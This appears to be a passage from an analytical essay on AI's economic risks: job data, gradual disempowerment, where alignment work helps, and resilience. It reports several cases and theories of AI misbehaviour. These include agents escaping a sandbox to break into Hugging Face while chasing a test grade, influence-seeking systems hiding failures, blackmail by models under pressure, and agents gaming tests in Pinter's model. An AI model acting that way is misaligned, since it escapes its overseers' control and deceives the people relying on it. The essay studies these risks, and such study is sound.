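Job adverts also suggest that employers still want people in exposed occupations. Flight found that by April 2026, adverts on Indeed for software engineers and accountants had each risen 18 per cent since May 2025. Adverts for jobs in customer service and in banking and finance had risen 9 per cent, while adverts overall had fallen 4 per cent. Software adverts had already fallen a lot by May 2025, so part of their rise is a recovery, and adverts for experienced engineers don't help new graduates.

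The latest American jobs report, published on 4 December, was weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, and the government reduced its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A change of 6,000 is well within the margin of error in an economy with more than 150 million jobs. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, but only because the labour force shrank by 178,000. If all those people had stayed in the labour force but been unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.1 per cent.

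The job losses do not look much like an AI slump. Couriers, hotels and restaurants lost the most jobs. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* shows little or no change in the information industry or in professional and business services, where one would expect AI to cut jobs first. Financial firms are a possible exception, as they have lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Meanwhile, the data-centre boom has been creating jobs in construction and manufacturing.

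The share of unemployed Americans who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks is worth watching, because in the layoff model automation is so damaging when people cannot find new work. That share was 28 per cent, or about 1.9 million people, which Indeed's researchers call the highest outside a recession since 1950, according to Infokava. But the share can also rise because fewer people are newly unemployed. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the number out of work for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, and total unemployment fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

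For the US unemployment rate to reach 10.2 per cent by June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 550,000 a month from November 2026. It grew by about 350,000 a month between December 2007 and October 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

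## Could people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state?

People could slowly lose power over the economy and the government while output rises and every AI system appears to work, a process called gradual disempowerment. A slump like the one in Citrini's scenario, by contrast, would show up in the unemployment figures within months. Writers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment would end in a crash or with people living comfortably but without influence, or whether people would fight back and prevent both.

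### Systems that pursue what people can measure

An early account is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an online essay by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. A police chief who wants fewer reported crimes can try many methods and keep whichever lowers the number. She cannot learn to prevent crime this way, because the number leaves out crimes that nobody reports. Christiano argues that AI can search through far more methods than a person can, so it will make measurable goals much easier to reach and help less with the others. A policing system trained to reduce complaints might at first catch more burglars, but later discover that discouraging complaints and hiding its failures works better.

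People would notice some of this and change the measure, and Christiano expects these fixes to work for a while. Eventually the systems become so complex that people need AI to check the AI, and they have to train that AI on some measure too. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because most of them really would be getting richer.

The second half of the essay describes a sudden breakdown. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wanted more influence would also score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. A few might misbehave early; for example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. If people fix these small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them into doing more.

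At some point, people depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few systems in conditions unlike their training, and they fail. Their failures make conditions more unusual for the remaining systems, so more of them fail. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. This is correlated failure, as in the hospital whose backups run the same software, but here some of the failed systems then compete with people for control.

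The agents that broke into Hugging Face are some evidence for the first half of the story, but weaker evidence for the second half, because they were pursuing a passing grade rather than lasting influence. There is also reason to doubt the breakdown, since an AI system that already ran a profitable company would lose a great deal in a crash and might help to prevent one.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI's long-term effects, argued in the comments that any halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo earlier damage, such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. People who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose almost everything. In the same discussion, Christiano conceded that the slow phase might look quite brief to an onlooker. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment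 well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Companies that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In his story, software learns to manage a company's staff better than managers do, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can deal with one another faster than with people. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and the last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

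Goods are now cheap and plentiful, so a regulator who has to prove harm to consumers has no case. The companies stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, and auditors lose the records they relied on. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing production for its own sake, they already rely on those companies for basic needs. In the end the companies use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive.

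Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. Fixing or closing a single company would therefore achieve little unless people also reduced the pressure to compete.

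One reason a company with human shareholders might go on producing things that do nobody any good is that such companies grow faster. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. If one reinvests everything and the other pays half its profit to its owners, the first will be nearly six times as large as the second after 20 years. A market could fill up with companies like the first.

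Growth alone does not cost owners control of their company, though. The larger company's shareholders could tell it to pay them, and they would be very rich. The story works only if they can no longer give that order, or can no longer tell whether the company has obeyed. In Critch's story, even the boards cannot tell what their companies' true objectives are, so misalignment may matter more to it than his emphasis on competition suggests.

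### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most systematic version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They say that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also because institutions need them. An employer needs workers who are alive and reasonably willing, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. The importance of this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

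Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American output, and that around 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, the money that now pays for labour goes elsewhere. This change can begin before AI is capable enough to replace workers, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless. Data centre operators might also outbid households for land and electricity, so some necessities could become unaffordable even in a growing economy.

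Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it. A harmless early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

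Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not correct failing ones, as when governments restrain companies, because institutions can influence each other whether or not people benefit. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Similar incentives are at work across society. Companies want lighter regulation, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and some people want AI companions.

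None of this requires a misaligned system, since each AI might do exactly what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it.

### A government that lives on AI profits

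In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. The government therefore has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, even if its officials care nothing for them.

Suppose $1 billion spent on schools raises the pupils' lifetime earnings by $4 billion. If the government taxes earnings at 30 per cent, it eventually gets back $1.2 billion. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling raises earnings by only $500 million, the government gets back $150 million. It might still pay for the schools out of principle or fear of the voters, but it would make more money by building a power station for data centres.

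People's bargaining position also weakens. If 90 per cent of revenue comes from taxes on AI companies, a strike by everyone else puts at most a tenth of it at risk. The government has much more to fear from an AI company that threatens to move abroad. Meanwhile, most citizens live on payments that the government can reduce. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution restores people's incomes but makes them dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. Yet taxing AI and paying people an income is also the obvious response to the lay-offs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model.

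People would still be able to vote and would far outnumber the owners of AI companies, so their influence would depend largely on whether elections still constrain governments that no longer need to fear strikes or mutinies.

The closest real cases are "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause it. The danger is probably greater for weak democracies than for established ones. This comparison may understate the risk from AI, because oil states still need human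 soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them.

### Many small harms and an ordinary shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes many lesser harms that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases work in a similar way, as individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a disaster in a single event.

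Her example is set in 2040. AI assistants manipulate people with false evidence tailored to their beliefs, and public debate has nearly broken down. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance is so widespread that people watch what they say and trust their institutions less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. She also lists the infringement of people's rights as a harm.

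The harms are more dangerous in combination. If a large bank's payment system failed for a day today, most customers would grumble and wait. In a society like the one Kasirzadeh describes, the same failure could coincide with a forged recording of the central bank's governor admitting that the deposits are gone. Hardly anyone would believe the official denial, and many families would have no savings to see them through the week. An ordinary fault could turn into a bank run and then a riot.

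A rough calculation shows how much lost resilience could matter. Let *R* be the largest shock that a society can absorb, and suppose that the chance of a bigger one in any year is

*e*^(−*R*).

If *R* is 7, a shock too big to absorb comes about once in 1,100 years. If *R* falls to 3.5, one comes about once in 33 years, even though the shocks are no worse than before. This result depends heavily on how quickly shocks become rarer as they get bigger. If the chance of a shock too big to absorb is instead proportional to 1/*R*, halving *R* only doubles it. Wars seem closer to this second pattern, so the first calculation may exaggerate the danger. Nobody knows how to measure *R* for a whole society.

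Chin offers the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for this kind of risk, because markets had taken years to hand trading over to computers. The crash was sudden, but prices recovered quickly.

In Kasirzadeh's account, many warning signs would appear, such as outages, unemployment and unrest. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows, public services improve and crime falls, while people have less and less say in any of it. This could become the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki treat as a separate endpoint, but it would not be a societal collapse. In the harsher version, people in a rich economy can no longer get food or electricity, which would be a collapse for them.

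A measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. A government worried about blackouts might let AI run the power grid. Blackouts could become rarer, but after twenty years there might be nobody left who could run the grid without AI.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the people in these stories are implausibly passive. He examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues in detail, and objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Feedback can also reduce a danger, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because a room is too warm. People who lose their jobs or freedoms organise, and this can slow a technology down or change its direction.

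Jedlička gives historical examples of workers resisting automation, including the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also doubts that every country would decline in the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies.

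His charge is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance, although governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution but think AI-assisted policing could make both ineffective. Still, resistance mostly fails or makes matters worse in both accounts, and a convincing forecast would need to explain why it fails in some countries and not in others.

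Resistance has usually worked because somebody needed the people resisting. Screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios could not make programmes without them. Studios with AI that wrote good scripts would have had less reason to give in. Even the Luddites, whose employers did need workers, lost after the government sent in thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

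Competition between countries and people's dependence on AI companies also make resistance harder. Christiano expects some states to slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's stories, governments cannot shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Jedlička himself imagines "AI-loyalists" who would defend the industry because their livelihoods depend on it, so a backlash might divide a country without stopping AI.

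Countries have given up useful technologies and stayed rich. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and most EU countries grow no genetically modified crops. Giving up AI would probably cost far more, because AI could affect almost every industry as well as the armed forces.

Both sides could be right about different periods. In a simple model, people's influence runs on a scale from 0 to 100, competition removes 3 points a year, and resistance wins back 5 per cent of the influence people still have. At 80 points, people win back 4 a year, which more than covers the loss. At 60 the gains and losses balance. At 40 people win back only 2, so their influence keeps falling. If real societies work anything like this, successful resistance today is poor evidence that resistance would succeed later. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a government can still push back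 while people do most of the work and pay most of the taxes.

Many writers expect a "technological singularity", a threshold in AI development after which society would change profoundly. Jedlička also thinks that this expectation alone could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". He compares it to a bank run, in which the fear that a bank will fail can be enough to make it fail. People who believed that AI was about to make them powerless might revolt, and a government that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead might start a conflict. The fall in American shares after the Citrini memo may have been a very small example.

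Such an upheaval could stop AI development, but if the authorities suppressed it, it could strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička's argument therefore makes a smooth decline look less likely but adds another route to severe disruption, which requires neither a misaligned system nor AI as powerful as people fear. The argument is hard to test because it fits almost any course of events. He does not specify when resistance would win, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt.

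### Signs that the process is under way

Growth figures cannot show whether people are losing influence, because output could rise even as they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several other measures, which the table combines with some that follow from the other accounts.

| What to watch | What a change might mean | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | People are losing their main claim on what the economy produces | Long records; about 60 per cent in the United States |
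| Consumer spending as a share of output | Companies are producing less for people | Long records; about 70 per cent in the United States |
| Company decisions and spending that AI handles without approval | Owners and managers are losing control | No standard measure |
| AI's role in drafting laws and deciding cases | Citizens and officials are losing control | No standard measure |
| Recovery time after shocks of similar size | Society is becoming less resilient | Figures for single events, such as blackouts |
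| Success of attempts to withdraw an AI system | People can or cannot still reverse a decision | Scattered cases |

Long-run data do not show that AI is disempowering people. By some measures, labour's share of American income has been falling since about 2000, long before today's AI. Household consumption is only around 40 per cent of China's output, mainly because the country saves and invests so much. The share of Americans who trust their government fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to roughly a fifth in recent years, mostly before modern AI.

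Comparing industries and countries would provide better evidence. If AI is the cause, the labour share should fall faster in those that use it heavily, and the fall should start after they adopt it. Researchers could compare Singapore, where AI use is unusually common, with similar economies that have been slower to adopt it. They could also track how much of the economy is devoted to building and running AI. American data-centre construction is substantial, but it is only about 0.3 per cent of the country's output, excluding chips, so the economy is still very far from one that has stopped producing for people.

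Measures of human control could also fail in the way Christiano describes. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan. A bank could report perfect compliance while one employee approved 2,000 loans in an eight-hour day, spending about 14 seconds on each. An inspector would learn more by checking how often the employee overrules the AI system and whether the bank can still lend when the system is off.

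## Which of these outcomes would alignment work prevent?

The argument's fourth premise is that alignment work lowers the chance of severe disruption or collapse. One way to test this is to imagine that every AI system does exactly what its operator intends, and then ask which collapse scenarios could still happen. If a harm would happen anyway, alignment research is probably the wrong way to prevent it.

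| Route | Would the harm still happen? | Most direct remedy | What alignment could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Mostly no | Alignment, backed by security | |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes, because the operator intends it | Security | Models that refuse harmful requests |
| Herding in markets | Yes | Financial regulation | Trading systems that obey the law |
| A bust in AI investment | Yes | Financial regulation | Fewer accidents that frighten customers away |
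| Lost jobs and spending | Yes | Tax and income policy | Little, and it may speed up the losses |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, in most versions | Political reform | Systems that report honestly and stop when told to |

Successful alignment work would clearly prevent unauthorised actions. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandbox, and if they had, they would not have broken into Hugging Face. Alignment work would also prevent Critch's production web, to the extent that the owners have lost control of their companies. The other routes to collapse may be good reasons to act, but mainly for bank supervisors, tax authorities and legislators.

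Gradual disempowerment is the clearest case where alignment falls short, since it does not require any system to disobey. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that officials could keep their formal authority after losing real influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including faster and more representative democratic processes and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in areas such as law, but they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Some of these remedies need alignment, since an AI delegate meant to argue for a citizen's interests is useless if it pursues something else.

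### How much alignment helps with misbehaving agents

The answer for unauthorised actions is only "mostly no" because an AI needs more than good motives to do exactly what someone intends. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even when it is mistaken about what that is. In Anthropic's tests, most of the models that broke into real systems believed the targets were simulated. An aligned model could have made the same mistake, and cutting the internet connection would have prevented the harm whether or not the model was aligned. This section's test therefore overstates what alignment alone can do.

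Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that language models learn coercion from human writing, which is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. They therefore see blackmail by a model under pressure as an extension of ordinary bargaining, which training can suppress only in some circumstances. They still consider such training essential, but put more weight on managing incentives and where people deploy the systems. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how often training would fail to suppress this behavior.

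Companies lose money when their AI agents misbehave, so the market might solve the problem without much help from researchers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines this possibility with a model of an economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper does not represent the bank's views.

Each firm in the model gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts an amount *b* to something the owner does not want, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the test, so it diverts capacity until

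*mπ* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

Here *π* is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, *ψ* and *b*₀ describe how much the agent values the score, and *m* is the share of profits people can expect to keep. This share falls if there is a risk of an economy-wide loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *π* = 1, *ψ* = 20 and *b*₀ = 10. With no risk of a common loss, *m* is 1 and the agent diverts 10 units. With a 20 per cent chance of losing half of all output, *m* falls to 0.9 and the agent diverts about 12.2 units, because profits are worth less to it while the test score is worth as much as before. The more capacity agents divert, the more likely the common loss becomes, which can lead them to divert even more.

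Price changes have the opposite effect. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If that raised *π* to 1.1, diversion would drop back to about 10.2 units. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy may settle with either little diversion and high profits or a lot of diversion and low profits.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks that reduce an agent's incentive to divert capacity. If every firm does this, the agents become more useful and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. More checking therefore doesn't always leave people better off, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can. This supports the fourth premise if firms act together.

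The model contains no measurements of real agents. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. These estimates are weak evidence about whether AI systems are misaligned, and Pinter presents the exercise only as exploratory.

### When the operator is the problem

Misuse is hard to classify because a model's developer and its user may want different things. If a criminal persuades a chatbot to help him attack a water company, the chatbot does what its user wants but its developer forbids. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes misalignment as a tendency to act against the intentions of both developers and users, so by that definition this chatbot is not misaligned.

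Developers do use alignment techniques to make models refuse such requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues, much as Nielsen does, that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model trained to be helpful and honest is more useful to a poisoner than one that gives vague or false answers.

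Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about future systems that outperform people at virtually all intellectual work, and they expect any such trade-off to be less severe today. They also don't think it is inevitable, since a system aligned with everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest. To prevent misuse, they recommend making models harder to manipulate, limiting what models can do even if they are misaligned, and above all good governance. For a water company, the nearest equivalents are ordinary security measures, such as closing old accounts and keeping the pumps on a separate network.

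### What should "alignment" mean?

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish "direct alignment", which is alignment with the operator, from "social alignment", which takes into account everyone the system affects. In their example, a man builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarised. The system has failed at direct alignment if this dismays him, and at social alignment if he knows and does nothing. The software is identical in both cases, so an engineer could not tell by inspecting it which failure had occurred.

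Korinek and Balwit count job losses among the harms that AI can impose on people who never agreed to them. Social alignment can allow some of these losses if an AI system creates enough value to justify them. But someone has to decide what balance society wants, and there may be no consistent answer. Suppose three voters rank an automation tax, a basic income and doing nothing as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
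|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Tax | Basic income | Nothing |
| Ben | Basic income | Nothing | Tax |
| Carla | Nothing | Tax | Basic income |

Two of the three prefer the tax to a basic income, two prefer a basic income to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to the tax. No AI system could obey all three majorities. Korinek and Balwit would have AI systems follow preferences that society broadly shares, such as saving lives, and leave the remaining conflicts to governance.

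O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give alignment an even wider meaning. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing or the environment, so people must align the economy first. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects growth in output as a goal for rich countries.

One of their remedies is "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to the extreme. For example, an AI system told to maximise a factory's output might drain the local river. A system told to fill the factory's orders and keep the river above a certain level would be less likely to do so. Their other remedies include capping the energy that data centres use, turning the main AI companies into non-profits, and favouring specialised tools over agents.

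O'Neill and colleagues prefer guaranteed work to a basic income for people who lose their jobs, because they think a basic income could leave people without a sense of purpose. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs estimated in 2013 to be easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, that pattern had weakened or even reversed. If AI replaces teachers and therapists, paying them their old salaries may not make up for the loss of their work.

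O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger case about jobs and inequality than about misbehaving agents. They claim that developing very capable AI in a growth economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers don't train models to maximise national output, and the game-playing program that ignored the coin would have made the same mistake if a cooperative had built it. An economy without shareholders can also neglect safety, as the Soviet Union did when it ran the reactors at Chernobyl despite a known design flaw. O'Neill and colleagues offer no evidence that a post-growth economy would produce safer AI, and no such economy has yet built advanced systems to compare.

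Economic pressure can still affect how much alignment work gets done, as Nick Couldry stresses in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to check it. But Pachocki called for pacing AI's self-improvement instead of halting development, because he considered self-improvement necessary to stay at the frontier. Couldry blames the profit motive, though a government racing a rival could reason the same way.

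*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together. For example, a gym might be paid for its members' lasting health instead of through their fees, and governments might tax zero-sum financial speculation more heavily. The paper treats the cost of measuring such outcomes as an open problem. Companies might also game the measures, since a gym paid for healthy members would have a reason to turn away sick people.

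In online discussions of AI safety, some people argue that a fall in the share of people who work should itself count as an alignment risk. They think mass unemployment is far more likely than a machine takeover. They expect unemployment to kill many people and to weaken governments just when those governments need to deal with dangerous AI.

The evidence on whether unemployment raises death rates is mixed. Harvey Brenner told the US Congress in the 1970s that each additional percentage point of unemployment raised deaths by about 2 per cent. Christopher Ruhm later compared American states and found that deaths fell slightly when unemployment rose, partly because fewer people died on the roads. Losing a job does seem dangerous for the individual worker. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent higher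 than expected in the year after a lay-off. Mass unemployment could therefore cause deaths, but Brenner's figure is a poor basis for predicting how many.

The wide meaning has the advantage of including such harms. A company's models could obey every instruction and still put half a town out of work. But the wide meaning also covers problems that need entirely different skills, so a grant for "alignment" in this sense could fund either tax reform or computer science. Christiano prefers the narrow meaning partly for this reason, and partly because he considers many of the additional problems less urgent.

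The wide meaning of "misaligned" can also make the argument for alignment work look stronger than it is. Someone might cite unemployment as evidence that "misaligned" AI threatens the economy, then ask for money to make AI systems follow instructions. The word would then mean different things in the description of the danger and in the proposed remedy. Anyone who argues from lost jobs has to defend policies that would replace income or create work.

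### Could better alignment cost more jobs?

An employer who can't trust an AI agent with the accounts has a reason to keep the accountant. Korinek and Balwit point out that delegation succeeds only if the agent is aligned enough and has enough freedom to use its abilities. Better alignment would let employers give agents more freedom, and some employers would then need fewer people.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model illustrates how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, AI did a task for 30 per cent of the wage, and five competing firms each automated 63 per cent of their tasks. If misbehaving AI also caused losses worth 20 per cent of the wage on each task it did, the firms would save less by automating and would automate only 43 per cent. Perfect alignment would remove those losses and bring the figure back up to 63 per cent.

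This effect is smaller if companies deploy AI even when they cannot trust it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies can profit from using AI whose work nobody has checked, because others bear part of the risk. Misalignment would then do little to protect jobs. Misbehaviour that companies have not noticed would also not deter them from using AI.

Better alignment could raise wages. In Pinter's model, when agents stop wasting capacity, the amount of useful AI increases. This makes each worker more productive, so firms want more labour. If a 1 per cent increase in useful AI raises output by 0.3 per cent, a 25 per cent increase raises wages by about 7 per cent. But the model assumes that production always needs people, so it doesn't cover the case where AI replaces them altogether.

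There is little direct evidence on how many jobs depend on employers' distrust of AI. Even if the number is large, keeping AI unreliable would be a poor way to protect workers, because it would expose everyone to accidents. A government could encourage alignment and prepare for the lay-offs with income support and retraining.

### Could an economic crisis make AI less safe?

A crisis could reduce the money available for safety work. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. A wider crash could reduce funding from philanthropists, universities and AI companies at once.

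A company short of cash might also cut its safety team before the engineers who build its products, or release a model early to bring in revenue. But companies face that pressure in good times too. In 2023 OpenAI promised that a fifth of the computing power it had secured would go to research on controlling far more capable AI. It disbanded the team responsible the following year, in the middle of the boom. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said safety had become a lower priority than products.

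A bust could also make AI safer for a while, because companies would have less money for chips and larger models. In an extension of Pinter's model, a common loss reduces saving and therefore AI capacity in the next period, so agents divert less until the economy rebuilds that capacity. The overall effect of a real crisis would depend on whether safety budgets fell faster than spending on new models and whether governments still had time to supervise AI companies. Funders could limit the damage by paying multi-year grants in advance and keeping reserves.

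### Alignment or resilience?

A society can also prepare for AI failures without knowing how to prevent them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues argue that restricting what AI systems can do becomes harder as the technology spreads. They recommend adapting society so that a given capability does less harm. Suppose criminals can use AI to find flaws in hospital software. The authorities can try to stop them from using AI this way, the hospital can fix the flaws before an attack succeeds, and staff can keep paper records so that treatment continues after a successful attack. The paper calls these steps avoidance, defence and remedy.

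People can build resilience without knowing in advance what will cause a failure. Paper records help whether a misaligned agent, a criminal or a faulty update caused it. Sweden's central bank has been working with banks and shops so that people can buy essentials by card when the network is down, a precaution that isn't specific to AI. Deposit insurance and unemployment benefits similarly help in financial crises and slumps, whatever the cause.

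Resilience also weakens the argument's second premise, that some systems will act in ways people cannot readily correct. If a hospital's wards can work without the scheduling system, staff can switch it off and investigate. This ability also preserves some human influence over the longer term, because people who can still run an institution without AI can threaten to stop using it there.

But spare capacity costs money, and competition tends to reduce it. A hospital that trains its staff to work without AI will look more expensive than one that doesn't, until the AI system fails. Resilience also offers less protection against an agent that responds to repairs, since the agent might corrupt the backups too. And resilience does little to reverse a gradual loss of influence once people no longer have the skills to take over.

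As a rough comparison of alignment with resilience, suppose a third of the total danger comes from misaligned systems and a programme of alignment research would remove half of that third, reducing the total by about 17 per cent. If the same money spent on resilience removed a fifth of the danger from every source, it would reduce the total by 20 per cent. Doing both would reduce it by about 33 per cent, slightly less than the sum because they would sometimes prevent the same disaster.

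All these numbers are invented, and different ones could easily change the ranking. If misaligned systems account for two-thirds of the danger, the alignment programme removes 33 per cent of the total and resilience still removes 20 per cent. The two efforts also need people with different skills, such as machine-learning researchers and power engineers, so they compete less than a single budget would suggest.

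## Why act now instead of waiting for clearer evidence?

Someone who accepts that alignment work could prevent a disaster may still prefer to wait. Researchers will know more in five years about which systems are dangerous, and nobody can recover money spent on the wrong problem.

"Waiting" can mean delaying research or delaying the use of AI. A government could fund alignment research this year while letting hospitals buy AI scheduling systems, or it could make the hospitals wait and fund no research. A good reason to delay the purchases may therefore not justify delaying the research.

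### Why proponents want to start early

Research takes time. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had tested on video games and simulated robots. A version of this method didn't reach the general public until ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Some of the delay was spent waiting for language models good enough to use it, so a determined effort might have been quicker. But a company that noticed the need in 2022 would have benefited from the work others had already done.

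Widespread use is also hard to reverse. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it, as with technologies that people's lives come to depend on. AI already shows small signs of this. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers, more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Not wanting to work without a tool is much milder than being unable to run a hospital without one, but the developers had been using these tools for only a few years.

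A company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Research done beforehand makes restraint easier, because a company that already has a tested safeguard loses less time by using it.

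Finally, the evidence that would convince everyone might arrive too late to be of use.

### Acting before the consequences are clear

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. In its early days, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could have foreseen what cars would do to cities and the air, and people had built their towns around driving by the time these effects were visible.

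Collingridge's dilemma is that by the time a technology's harms are clear, the technology is often hard to change. This is a reason not to wait, but acting early also has a risk, because the harms are still hard to predict. An alignment researcher today may be working on a problem that turns out to be minor. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, and watching for mistakes, rather than trying harder to predict.

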